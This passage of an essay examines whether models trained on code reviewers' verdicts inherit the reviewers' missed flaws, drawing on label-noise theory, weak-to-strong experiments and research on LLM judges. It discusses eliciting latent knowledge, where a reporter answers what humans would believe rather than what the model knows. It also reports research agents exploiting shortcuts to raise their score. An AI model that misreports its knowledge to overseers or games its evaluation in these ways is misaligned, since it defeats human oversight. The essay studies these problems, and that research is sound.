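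In early 2024, human reviewers left 3.96 comments per thousand changed lines in the merged pull requests they reviewed. By June 2026, the rate fell to 1.82 for code with no trace of AI use and 1.44 for code with a trace, such as a coding agent's signature in the project history. Many uses of AI leave no trace, so the first group certainly includes AI-written code.

Comments per line fell mostly because changes got longer, though reviewers also comment somewhat less on each change. In early 2024, the average reviewed pull request had about 370 changed lines and 1.4 comments. In June 2026, those without traces of AI averaged about 600 lines and 1.1 comments, and those with traces averaged about 770 lines and 1.1 comments. The decline probably matters, because longer changes are likely to have more places where a reviewer could miss a flaw, and the Chromium OS reviewers did worse on changes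 that were spread more widely.

The share of pull requests that receive any human review has been more stable. It stayed near 80% for pull requests without traces of AI. For those with traces, it was typically about eight percentage points lower, though this gap disappears when the researchers weight projects by their number of contributors. The share fell sharply for accounts that submit hundreds of pull requests a quarter, often by automation, from about half in early 2024 to a fifth in June 2026. In projects that were active throughout, it fell less, to around 40%.

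Bodkin and colleagues call these figures a loose proxy for attention. Reviewers may have moved their discussion elsewhere or left routine remarks to AI reviewers. Lines in generated files count as changed, although nobody would comment on them. A comment also does not necessarily identify a flaw.

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software firm whose chief technology officer had told staff to double their output of merged pull requests with AI. The firm reached the target in the tenth month. By then each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests, automated reviewers had taken over much of the work, and a growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without a comment. Yet developers did not undo or repair merged changes any more often than before. Either the lighter reviews were still catching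 the flaws that mattered, perhaps with help from the automated reviewers, or there were additional flaws that nobody had noticed yet and so nobody had undone or repaired.

Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 239 practitioners, 61% of whom require more evidence before approving such code. If they still had doubts about a change, 44% would block it if AI had written it, compared with 19% if a person had. Reviewers may not apply the standards they report, and the experiments on this are inconclusive. The paper describes a laboratory study of 28 students by Tang and colleagues, in which students put more effort into some kinds of checking and performed better when told that a language model had written the code. It also describes a much larger experiment by Singh and colleagues (2026), who asked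 385 developers whether to accept a revision to some code. Labelling the revision as human or AI work had no clear effect on the decisions, but making the code more complex led developers to accept more incorrect revisions.

Singh and colleagues' finding about complexity matters more for predicting approval than their finding about labels. If agents produce longer and more complicated changes, reviewers with the same standards and knowledge may approve a larger share of the flawed ones. The training record would then contain more false approvals.

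### Flaws that nobody could plant

Premise 2 is beyond reasonable doubt for ordinary work, but the measurements don't show how far reviewers would fall short on work beyond human ability. Researchers have to understand a flaw to plant it, and they have to be able to show that it is there to count it as missed. Braz and colleagues ended each session by pointing to the vulnerability and explaining it to the participant, and the Chromium OS data includes only flaws that somebody eventually found and fixed.

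Reviewers in these studies therefore missed flaws mainly because they were not looking, lacked the necessary knowledge or had too little time. The studies include hardly any reviewers who could not follow the work even with help, although those reviewers matter most for premise 4. There is no good reason to assume that a detection rate of 29% or 21% would hold for superhuman work. The true rate could be much lower, partly because machines may make errors where people have never had to look. It could also be higher if the systems that produce the work make it easy to inspect.

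Researchers can imitate the problem by giving reviewers work from a field they do not know and having experts in that field supply the ground truth. This is closer to the real problem than planting a bug in a page of Java. But experts could teach those reviewers what they lack in a few years, while for work that no expert understands, there may be nobody who can teach the reviewers.

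## Which errors a model of reviewers inherits

Premise 3 of the objection is that a good predictor of reviewers' verdicts reproduces their misses. A real predictor also makes errors of its own, so to isolate the inherited ones, we can start with an imaginary predictor that has learned the verdicts perfectly. If that predictor would miss a flaw, then predicting the same reviewers more accurately can't catch it.

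Let q(x) be the probability that a reviewer drawn at random from the training record objects to artifact x. If reviewers approve everything they don't object to, q(x) = 1 − p(x). Knowing q(x) exactly is like showing x to an unlimited number of these reviewers and measuring the fraction who object.

### What a perfect predictor could catch

Suppose that 1,000 code changes include 60 with serious flaws, 20 each of kinds A, B and C. Reviewers object to flaw A 60% of the time, flaw B 20% of the time, and flaw C 5% of the time, the same rate at which they object to sound work. The table compares one reviewer with a perfect predictor at two thresholds.

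| Kind of change | Number | q | One reviewer objects to | Flagged if q > 0.5 | Flagged if q > 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 940 | 0.05 | 47 | 0 | 0 |
| Flaw A | 20 | 0.6 | 12 | 20 | 20 |
| Flaw B | 20 | 0.2 | 4 | 0 | 20 |
| Flaw C | 20 | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the predictor does what a majority of reviewers would do. It catches every A, although any one reviewer would miss eight of them. But it catches no B, while a single reviewer would catch four. Following the majority removes the misses of people who are usually right, along with the catches of people who are right when most others are wrong.

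At a threshold of 0.1, the predictor catches all 40 changes with flaws A and B and raises no false alarms. A single reviewer would catch 16 of those 40 and wrongly object to 47 sound changes. Premise 3 is false as stated, because a model trained only on reviewers' verdicts can catch flaws that most reviewers miss.

As before, the lower threshold makes the predictor a better screen but reduces its agreement with a randomly chosen reviewer, from 94.0% of changes to 92.8%.

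A random error is a mistake that varies from person to person or from day to day, and a systematic error is one that most reviewers make on the same kind of artifact. Averaging many verdicts removes random errors, such as reviewers' failures to notice flaw A. Their failures to notice B and C are systematic, but they object to B more often than to sound work, so a threshold on a perfect predictor's output can catch B, though no threshold can catch C.

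### Why some flaws leave no trace

Suppose a sound change x₁ and a change x₂ with flaw C have the same prediction, q(x₁) = q(x₂) = 0.05. Any screening rule that uses only the prediction is some function f of q, however complicated. Therefore f(q(x₁)) = f(q(x₂)), and the rule flags both changes or neither.

Although x₁ and x₂ contain different code, a learning algorithm cannot determine from the changes and verdicts alone whether x₂ is harmful. Suppose two worlds have the same changes and verdicts, but the pattern in x₂ corrupts data in one world and is harmless in the other. The training records are statistically identical, so an algorithm that learns only from them will treat x₂ the same way in both worlds and be wrong in one. It needs other information, such as a test result or knowledge that the model acquired in other training.

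Statisticians have proved general results of this kind for labels whose error rate depends on the item. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, consider a learner trained only on imperfect labels, where the most likely label is wrong for a share ε of items. With two possible labels and no further assumptions, no method can guarantee an error rate within ε/2 of the best achievable, however many labels it has. In the example, most reviewers approve B and C, so ε is 4% and the unavoidable gap is two percentage points. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, likewise conclude that learning from such labels is impossible without some correct labels or strong assumptions about the data.

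Zhu and colleagues show that training on the labels as if they were all correct comes close to the best guarantee any method can offer. Methods that clean the labels can improve on this guarantee only by assuming something about where the errors are.

The lower threshold catches B only because whoever set it at 0.1 knew that sound work never draws objections more than 5% of the time. The verdicts do not contain that fact, so the theorem's negative result applies to B as much as to C. If reviewers also objected to 20% of sound changes written in an unfamiliar style, the predictor would flag those along with B. To decide what a given level of objection means, a team therefore needs some artifacts it already knows to be sound or flawed.

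This problem is serious in practice because sound work that nobody wants can have a very high q, so a low threshold would send a lot of it to human reviewers. To reduce the problem, the team could ask reviewers to record whether they object to the code or to the idea, then train a predictor on objections to the code alone.

A perfect predictor with a well-placed threshold can catch only flaws that at least some reviewers react to, but it may catch far more of them than the average reviewer does. Suppose that one reviewer in 25 recognises flaw C and always objects to it, while the rest object 5% of the time as before. Then q, the probability that a reviewer objects, rises to 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.05, or about 0.09, and a threshold of 0.07 catches every instance of C.

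A real predictor has to estimate q from verdicts, which is hard when objections are rare. We would now expect about 18 objections in 200 verdicts on changes with flaw C, and about 10, give or take three by chance, in 200 verdicts on sound changes, so 200 verdicts are enough to notice a difference. If one change in 50 has the flaw, the company will collect those 200 verdicts in 10,000 reviews. If one change in 5,000 has it, the company needs a million reviews, more than the several hundred thousand in its record. In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, only one of 33 uninstructed reviewers found the password in the log. Reviewers could easily notice that flaw too rarely for a predictor to learn from their objections.

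The predictor must also be able to group the 200 changes together. Most changes get only one or a few verdicts, so a model estimates q by pooling verdicts on changes that look alike in its inputs. If the inputs do not distinguish flaw B from sound work, the model pools the 20 changes with the 940 and estimates q at 5.3% for all of them (51 objections in 960), losing the trace that B leaves in the verdicts.

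### When a model beats the judge it copies

The idea that a model could outdo the judge it copies is much older than language models. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, credits an early version of the method to Henry Wallace, later vice-president of the United States, who suggested in 1923 using linear models to work out what was on the minds of corn judges. A linear model multiplies each piece of information by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

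Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested whether such a model could be more accurate than the person. He used records of 861 psychiatric patients whom hospitals and clinics had diagnosed as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic. Each patient had taken the MMPI, a personality questionnaire that gives 11 scores. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had used these scores to rate every patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic.

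For each psychologist, Goldberg calculated the weights that best reproduced that person's ratings, without using the diagnoses. He then correlated the ratings of each psychologist and each model with the diagnoses. He called this correlation validity. A validity of 1 would be perfect and 0 would be useless.

| Source of the prediction | Validity |
|---|---|
| Formula built from actual diagnoses | 0.44 |
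| Average rating of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Model of that average | 0.33 |
| Typical model of one psychologist | 0.31 |
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |

The model outperformed the psychologist it was built to imitate in 86% of cases. When Goldberg built the models using data from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they still outperformed the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons.

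An equation from earlier research on judgement explains when this happens. It splits a judge's validity, rₐ, into two parts:

rₐ = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

- Rₑ measures how well the best linear model predicts the diagnoses from the scores.
- Rₛ measures how well a linear model predicts the judge's own ratings. Inconsistent judges have a low Rₛ.
- G is the correlation between the predictions of these two linear models. It is high if the judge gives the scores roughly the right weights.
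- C is the correlation between what the two linear models leave unexplained in the diagnoses and in the ratings. It is positive if the judge picks up real patterns that a weighted sum cannot express.

The model of the judge has a validity of G·Rₑ. It applies the judge's weights with perfect consistency but loses any insight that does not fit a weighted sum. It therefore beats the judge when

G·Rₑ·(1 − Rₛ) > C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²).

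The left side is the accuracy the judge loses through inconsistency, and the right side is the accuracy the judge gains from the subtler patterns. For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The left side is therefore about 0.072 and the right side about 0.045, so the model is more accurate than the psychologist.

For the average of all 29 psychologists, the left side falls to about 0.036 and the right side rises to about 0.053, so the model does worse than the average it was built from. Averaging had already cancelled most of the inconsistency, which left little for the model to remove. An approval predictor that learns from many reviewers is closer to Goldberg's model of the average than to his models of individuals. This evidence suggests that it would do better than a typical reviewer but not better than a large panel. It would still be useful, since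 no company can have 29 engineers read every change.

Consistency does not raise G. If a judge gives weight to an irrelevant score, the model does so every time. Goldberg quotes a warning from the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that when judges share a misconception about the value of some information, a model of them will misuse it too. The formula built from diagnoses reached 0.44, against 0.33 for the model of the average. The difference gives an idea of how much the psychologists' shared errors reduced accuracy, at least on a task where 11 numbers contained all the available information.

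Goldberg thought that his models worked by keeping a judge's sound strategy and removing the judge's inconsistency in applying it. Dawes doubted that the strategy mattered much. He and his colleague Bernard Corrigan generated 10,000 linear models with random weights, requiring only that each score count in the right direction. On Goldberg's patients, these had an average validity of 0.30, almost the same as the models of the psychologists. A model that weighted every score equally did better, at 0.34. Most of the benefit seems to come from applying almost any sensible formula consistently.

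Dawes concluded that experts are good at knowing what to look for and bad at combining what they find. He cites a study by Hillel Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded specific features and rated overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a statistical model that used the recorded features did predict survival. If code reviewers are similar, their remarks about particular lines could be more useful than their final verdicts, and a company that keeps only the verdicts loses that information. The weight given to each remark would have to be based on something other than the verdict.

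Later research supports Goldberg's finding but suggests a small gain for experts. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, combined 35 studies covering 52 judgement tasks, from medical diagnosis to forecasting share prices. The model was more accurate than the person in 42 tasks, with an average gain in correlation of 0.07. The gain was 0.12 for novices but only 0.03 for experts, which is too small to distinguish from zero in their data. They do not consider the difference between experts and novices firmly established, partly because it changed when they corrected for measurement error. Still, if a company's reviewers are already careful and consistent, a model of them is unlikely to be much better than they are.

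### Learning from many imperfect sources

Modern networks can learn far more complicated patterns than a weighted sum, but they too can outperform the people they learn from by cancelling random errors. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained networks to predict the next move in records of online chess games. Each network learned only from players below a certain rating, and the records did not include the ratings. The network limited to players rated up to 1000 and the one limited to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500.

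The networks outperformed the best of the players they learned from only when they played the move with the highest predicted probability. If a network instead chooses moves at random in proportion to their predicted probabilities, its expected performance is the average of the players' performances, which cannot exceed the best player's. Always choosing the most probable move amounts to a majority vote among the players, much like the threshold of 0.5 in the invented example.

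The vote helped most in a small number of positions. It raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. Weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and if different players blunder in different ways, each blunder gets few votes.

The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found that the moves in its training data were less varied. They suggest that random slips explain the difference between players rated 1000 and 1500, but not the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000. The latter may be a difference in knowledge, which a vote among people who lack it cannot supply. The team also warns that a model's ability to cancel out human errors is not evidence that it can find solutions no human expert could devise.

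In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe three ways a model can outperform everyone it learns from: denoising, selection and generalisation. They tested each by training language models on texts from simulated experts about invented people and places, so the models could not have known the facts beforehand.

Denoising requires independent errors. In one experiment, each of 100 simulated experts knew a random 20% of the facts and was wrong about the rest. A model trained on their texts answered more than 80% of questions correctly. For a typical fact, about 20 experts gave the right answer and the other 80 gave many different wrong answers, so the right answer was usually the most common.

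This result is less encouraging for approval prediction than it looks. A verdict has only two values, so all reviewers who are wrong about a piece of work give the same wrong answer. If 20 out of 100 reviewers recognise a flaw and object, the other 80 all approve and outvote them. This happens with flaw B. To recover the minority's knowledge, a team needs a threshold below 0.5 and some ground truth for choosing it.

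**Selection** can work even when most people share a misconception, as long as people contribute more on the subjects they know. Abreu and colleagues gave each expert knowledge of particular areas and varied how strongly the experts kept to them. With enough experts who mostly wrote about what they knew, the model became almost perfectly accurate, even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. For two experts a and b, the condition is that

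the average of (quality of a − quality of b) × (share from a − share from b) is above zero,

where quality is how good each expert's answer to a question is, and share is the proportion of the training answers to that question that come from each expert.

How a company assigns reviews therefore affects what a predictor can learn. Suppose that 5% of its engineers understand cryptography and object to 80% of changes with a certain cryptographic flaw, while everyone else objects to 5% of them, the same rate as for sound work. If the company assigns reviewers at random, q for the flaw is 0.0875, barely above the rate for sound work. If specialists review 90% of the changes that involve cryptography, q is 0.725, so even a threshold of 0.5 is low enough to catch the flaw, although the engineers know no more than before.

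**Generalisation** means combining what different people know to answer questions that no single source could answer. Abreu and colleagues tested this with questions that required two facts, each known to a different expert. They trained a model on the separate facts and on 80,000 examples of combining two facts known to the same expert. It answered 34% of the questions correctly, while a shortcut based on which names tend to occur together would have scored 20%. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, it answered more than 60% correctly.

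In code review, a model might catch a crash by combining two engineers' objections, one showing that a function sometimes returns nothing and the other that a second function fails when it receives nothing. However, the experiment was easier than learning from a review record would be, because the test questions never appeared in training and, in this part of the study, the experts never wrote anything false. A company's record may well contain changes with this combined flaw, which reviewers approved because none of them knew both facts. A predictor that fits the record closely learns to approve such changes. A capable model might not do so in practice, because it also knows things that it did not learn from the verdicts.

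### Judges who make the same mistakes

A natural response to imperfect reviewers is to collect more verdicts per artifact. How much this helps depends on how strongly their errors are correlated. Let n judges have errors with the same variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between any two judges' errors. The variance of their average error is

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For independent judges, ρ is zero and the variance is σ²/n. The average of n correlated judges is therefore only as precise as that of

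n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. As n grows, this number approaches 1/ρ and never passes it. If ρ is 0.25, ten judges are worth about three independent ones, and a million judges are worth four.

Judges' errors can correlate even when the judges don't copy each other. In the invented example, reviewers decide independently about any given change, but all of them are more likely to miss C (95%) than A (40%). Across the 60 flawed changes, that difference alone produces a correlation of 0.27 and a ceiling of about 3.8. The ceiling applies to the precision of an average error rate, so a low threshold can still catch every B. But more verdicts help only by making the estimate of q more precise, and q for flaw C is only 0.05.

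Researchers have recently measured these correlations among language models used as judges, which companies increasingly use in place of human reviewers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) showed 1,000 pairs of sentences to nine models from seven developers and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar judges could be equivalent to more than 2.6.

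The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while the expected rate for independent judges is about 0.02%. Among more sophisticated ways of combining the votes, the best stable method closed only 11% of the gap between the actual panel and an independent one, measured on a different set of questions.

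Kohli estimates that panels of human annotators are about twice as independent as panels of models. This comparison is hard to interpret because the study defines an error as a departure from the majority of 100 human annotators, so a mistake that most of them made would count as the right answer. The comparison therefore cannot detect the systematic errors that matter most for predicting approval. The evidence on human code reviewers is thinner, but it is also consistent with shared errors. In Chromium OS, the number of reviewers made no significant difference to whether security flaws got through review.

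More capable judges can have more strongly correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked model judges which of two answers was better and compared their choices with trusted labels. The errors of ten judges built from five small open models had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Choosing models from different companies helped little, because their errors were almost as correlated as those of models from the same company.

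Hossain and colleagues also found cases in which the minority was right, as with flaw B. The majority of the ten small judges was wrong on 319 comparisons, and removing one group of judges with similar errors made it right on 104 of them. Finding such groups takes outside information, and the methods they tested needed about 100 trusted labels. Even with those labels, no method of combining votes was best everywhere, and none beat a plain majority in their tests on factual accuracy.

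A company might instead use a fast predictor for most artifacts and pass the doubtful ones to a slower model that reasons before answering. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this arrangement on student essays, chatbot replies and similar work that people had already graded. Its fast judges were Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which, much like an approval predictor, return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

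Passing doubtful cases to a language model therefore saved money but added little accuracy. Even when the researchers used the correct answers to choose the threshold, the best combination beat the best single judge by only 2.7 percentage points. Some of these shared errors may reflect noisy human grades or unstated grading conventions. But a confident false approval is also unlikely to reach the language model, because the predictor passes on only the cases it is unsure about.

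Adding judges with different weaknesses to a panel is more useful than adding copies of a good judge, though it does not always make the majority vote more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to a panel of six leading ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. On a general set of comparisons, the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority vote of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. On a set of safety comparisons, where those three models were much less accurate, the larger panel was right 71.3% of the time and the three models 68.0%.

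## What a predictor knows and what it reports

An approval predictor built on a large language model has already learned from manuals, bug reports and a great deal of code before it trains on any reviewers' verdicts. It may therefore be able to tell flaw C from sound work, even though reviewers object to both equally rarely. One might expect the predictor to give changes with flaw C a low score, in which case premise 3 would fail for every flaw that the model can recognise and the reviewers cannot.

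Detecting a flaw does not guarantee a lower score, however. A neural network converts an artifact into long lists of numbers, called activations, and its final layers convert those into the output p(x). The activations may contain clear evidence that a change corrupts data, but if reviewers always approve such changes, a high output still best fits their verdicts.

### Translating or simulating

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines how to train a model to report information that it uses but does not output. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. For each sequence of actions the system considers, a prediction model forecasts what the vault's camera will show, and people judge whether the forecast looks good. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief replace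 the diamond with a fake that looks real on camera. The prediction model probably has to represent the swap somewhere in its activations to forecast the footage correctly, and that information is its latent knowledge.

Christiano and colleagues imagine adding a reporter, a network that reads the prediction model's activations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can supply training answers only for situations they understand, and two very different reporters would fit those answers perfectly. A direct translator finds the information about the diamond in the activations and puts it into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the footage would conclude. The two agree whenever people can tell what happened. But when the thief leaves a convincing fake, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that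 it is still there.

A simulator need not have the goal of pleasing people. According to *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge), the reporter might analyze the footage itself, much as a person would, and make little use of what the prediction model has worked out. It would then answer hard questions wrongly because its own analysis was too weak. An approval predictor could fail by using what it has learned about reviewers to predict that they will miss a flaw, or by judging code by the signs that reviewers look for and never drawing on the rest of what it has learned.

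### What the labels reward

Christiano and colleagues mostly assume that people's answers contain no mistakes, because even perfect answers do not guarantee that training produces a translator. Mistakes make a simulator more likely, and review records contain many. Suppose a company trains a predictor on 1,000 labelled artifacts. Reviewers judged 900 of them correctly and approved the other 100, which all have a flaw that reviewers always miss. A simulator matches every label, while a truthful reporter, which scores each artifact by whether it is sound, disagrees with 100 of them.

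Let each reporter give 99% to the verdict it predicts. Its logarithmic penalty is then −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, when the label agrees, and −ln 0.01, or about 4.61, when the label disagrees. The average penalties are

simulator: 0.01

truthful reporter: 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 4.61 ≈ 0.47.

The truthful reporter would still do worse than the simulator if it were less confident. Giving the 100 flawed artifacts a score of 50% would lower its average penalty to about 0.08, still eight times the simulator's, and moving those scores further towards approval would lower it more. More data of the same kind would not help either, since 100,000 artifacts would bring 10,000 disagreements.

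Without simulating a whole person, the reporter that fits best could be truthful except that it approves work whose only fault is a flaw people miss. A model that recognises the flaw easily can probably learn this exception easily, so getting better at recognising a flaw may just make a model better at predicting that people will approve work that has it.

Christiano and colleagues estimate how many labelling mistakes training could contain and still produce a truthful reporter. If training takes 10,000 examples, systematic errors must affect well under one label in 10,000. They think people could achieve such rates with great care, for instance by penalising only answers they are confident are wrong and re-examining any label that has an unusual influence on the result. Ordinary code reviews fall far short of this standard. Correcting a false approval in the training data would also change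 what the model predicts, because the label for that artifact would no longer record whether the reviewer approved it.

### Why training might still produce a truthful reporter

What a network learns does not depend only on how well it fits the labels. Training tends to favour simpler solutions, and developers can strengthen that tendency with a penalty for complexity. If K measures a reporter's complexity and λ is the weight on that penalty, training would prefer the truthful reporter in the example when

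λ × (K of the simulator − K of the truthful reporter) > 0.46.

Favoring simpler models in training could select a translator, which reports what the predictor knows, over a simulator, which reports what a human would conclude. A simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, whereas a translator only has to locate the relevant concepts in the predictor's activations. Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample in which the predictor grows and the people stay the same. If the predictor represented a room atom by atom, a translator would need a long computation to report how many people were in it. At some size, the translator becomes more complicated than a model of human reasoning. If so, favoring simplicity would protect least against simulators when the predictor is most capable.

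A limit on computing time might also favour the translator, because it can reuse results that the prediction model has already computed. But predicting what people will believe sometimes takes less computation than working out what is true. Suppose a thief rigs the camera to show the diamond permanently and will steal it only if nobody can notice. Once a reporter detects the rigged camera, it can predict that people will believe the diamond is still there, without working out whether the theft goes ahead. Christiano and colleagues still consider limits on computation more promising than limits on complexity, since training data with sufficiently hard problems might make simulating people too slow.

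The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* sorts 197 proposals for a better rule by the counterexamples to them. One proposal penalises a reporter if its answers change sharply when the world has barely changed. For example, a thief might raise a fake screen in front of the camera a little faster on each attempt. Once the screen goes up between two frames, the camera doesn't record it moving, and the simulator's answer flips while the translator's stays the same. But developers would have to use small changes in the prediction model's activations to measure small changes in the world. If the model stores its picture of the world as sentences, inserting "not" is a small change that reverses a sentence's meaning, and the rule would penalise the translator for correctly changing its answer.

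These counterexamples show how a method could fail, but not how often it would. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can construct one plausible case in which it fails, because they want methods that will work however capable models become. In practice, training could still produce a truthful reporter if the labellers' errors are too irregular for the network to copy, or if training ends before the network learns to copy them. Their worst cases leave out both possibilities, which experiments can test.

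### Experiments with weak supervisors

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model as a stand-in for the human reviewer. They trained the small model, the supervisor, on correct labels for a task. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on the supervisor's answers, mistakes included. To find out how well the student could have done, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels and called its score the ceiling. Their measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

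PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0 for a student model that only matches its supervisor and 1 for a student that does as well as it would with correct labels. In one experiment, AlexNet, an old image classifier, supervised a newer vision model. AlexNet identified 56.6% of the images correctly. The newer model reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with correct ones, so it recovered 7.6 of a possible 18.3 percentage points, a PGR of 0.42.

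The main experiments, at OpenAI, used language models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was roughly as capable as GPT-2. On chess puzzles, students recovered close to none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but could recover more than 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size. Results were weakest on reward modelling, which involved predicting which ChatGPT answers people preferred. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap there and almost never more than 20%. For comparison, recovering 10% of the gap on the image task would have meant an accuracy of 58.4%.

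Reward modelling is the closest of these tasks to approval prediction, because both involve people's verdicts on open-ended work. The "correct" labels in this test were human preferences, so even a perfect score would not have shown that a model can improve on people's judgement. The test measured how well a large model recovers those preferences from a small model's imitation of them. Burns and colleagues list the gap between the language-task and reward-modelling results as an open question.

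They did find that the length of training matters. With unlimited data, a student that fits its supervisor's labels should end up copying the supervisor exactly, which gives a PGR of zero. In reward modelling, students much larger than their supervisors often improved and then got worse within the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment raised PGR by about five percentage points, but finding that moment required correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. It derives limits on the student's error that depend on the supervisor's quality and the training objective, and warns that too much training makes the student overfit the supervisor's labels.

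Whether the student can copy the supervisor's errors matters even more. In a smaller experiment with science questions, Burns and colleagues gave the supervisor only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly. The student did hardly any better than its supervisor. When they replaced the supervisor's mistakes with random ones at the same rate, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

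The GPT-4 results may therefore be too encouraging. Larger students copied their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller ones, apparently because small models were hard for them to imitate. But language models train on vast amounts of human writing, so they can probably predict what people will think well. Burns and colleagues expect imitation to be a more serious problem when the supervisors are human. An approval predictor trained on human reviews is probably closer to the science experiment in which the student could copy every mistake.

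Another test compared a model's internal activations with its answers. On a set of language tasks, the researchers used correct labels to fit a simple readout, a weighted sum of the model's final activations. The readout was right 72% of the time on the original model and 78% after the model had trained on a weak supervisor's labels. The second figure was noticeably higher than the trained model's own accuracy. So the activations contained information about the right answers that the model's output did not reflect, and training on flawed labels had made that information easier to extract. However, the researchers again needed correct labels to extract it.

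"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also tests a method that needs no ground-truth labels. It adds a term to the training loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradict the labels it is trained on. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. No method worked in every setting, and reward modelling remained far from the ceiling. A student trained this way is no longer a pure approval predictor, because the method encourages it to depart from the verdicts.

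### Automated research on the same measure

Researchers have since used AI agents to search for better methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues first spent seven days tuning four published methods on a set of chat preferences, with a small open model supervising a larger one. Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

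One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, would be a natural one to try on a review record. It estimates how likely the supervisor is to be wrong about each example, using the supervisor's confidence and whether the larger model agrees. It then combines the supervisor's label with the larger model's prediction, relying mostly on the larger model where the label looks unreliable. In code review, the method would learn when reviewers tend to be wrong as well as what they decide.

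The agents used correct answers to find their methods, though. They could not see the labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive the PGR each time, so the hidden labels determined which methods they kept. They also found shortcuts. On a coding task, they worked out which solutions came from the same model and predicted correctness partly from each group's record. Wen and colleagues had chosen preference data that resisted such shortcuts. A company that wants to find flaws its reviewers miss has no comparable score to optimise unless it already has some ground truth about those flaws.

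The methods did not always transfer, either. The best one also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another failed on coding, where the larger model's own predictions were weak. The team also tried the method that estimates label errors on Claude Sonnet 4.0, using production data. Accuracy rose by half a percentage point, which is within the noise. They suspect they drew out too little of the model's knowledge, because they asked it only for a one-letter choice with no reasoning. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents that worked on ten problems scored by benchmarks or automated audits, and cautions that the results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise.

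### Asking whether the code is correct

If a piece of work has a flaw that every reviewer would miss, a truthful model should answer yes to "Would a reviewer approve this?" That question is therefore a poor way to screen for such flaws, and someone also has to ask "Is this correct?" If the model predicts approval but rates the work as faulty, the work is a good candidate for a closer look.

Several studies asked language models whether code was correct, using matched pairs of programs, one correct and one with a bug. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) gave five models a written requirement and a short Python program and asked whether the program met the requirement. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated that study with six newer models, added Java programs and checked the labels with stronger tests. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud,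 2026) tested 12 models on 114 pairs of circuit designs written in Verilog, a hardware description language, and confirmed every label by simulating the circuits. The table gives results for models that had to answer without explaining first.

| Code | Reviewer | Correct code rejected | Buggy code accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, original labels | Average of five older models | 41.9% | 11.5% |
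| Python and Java, audited labels | Average of six newer models | 10.6% | 1.0% |
| The same, after further corrections to the labels | The same six models | 3.7% | 1.0% |
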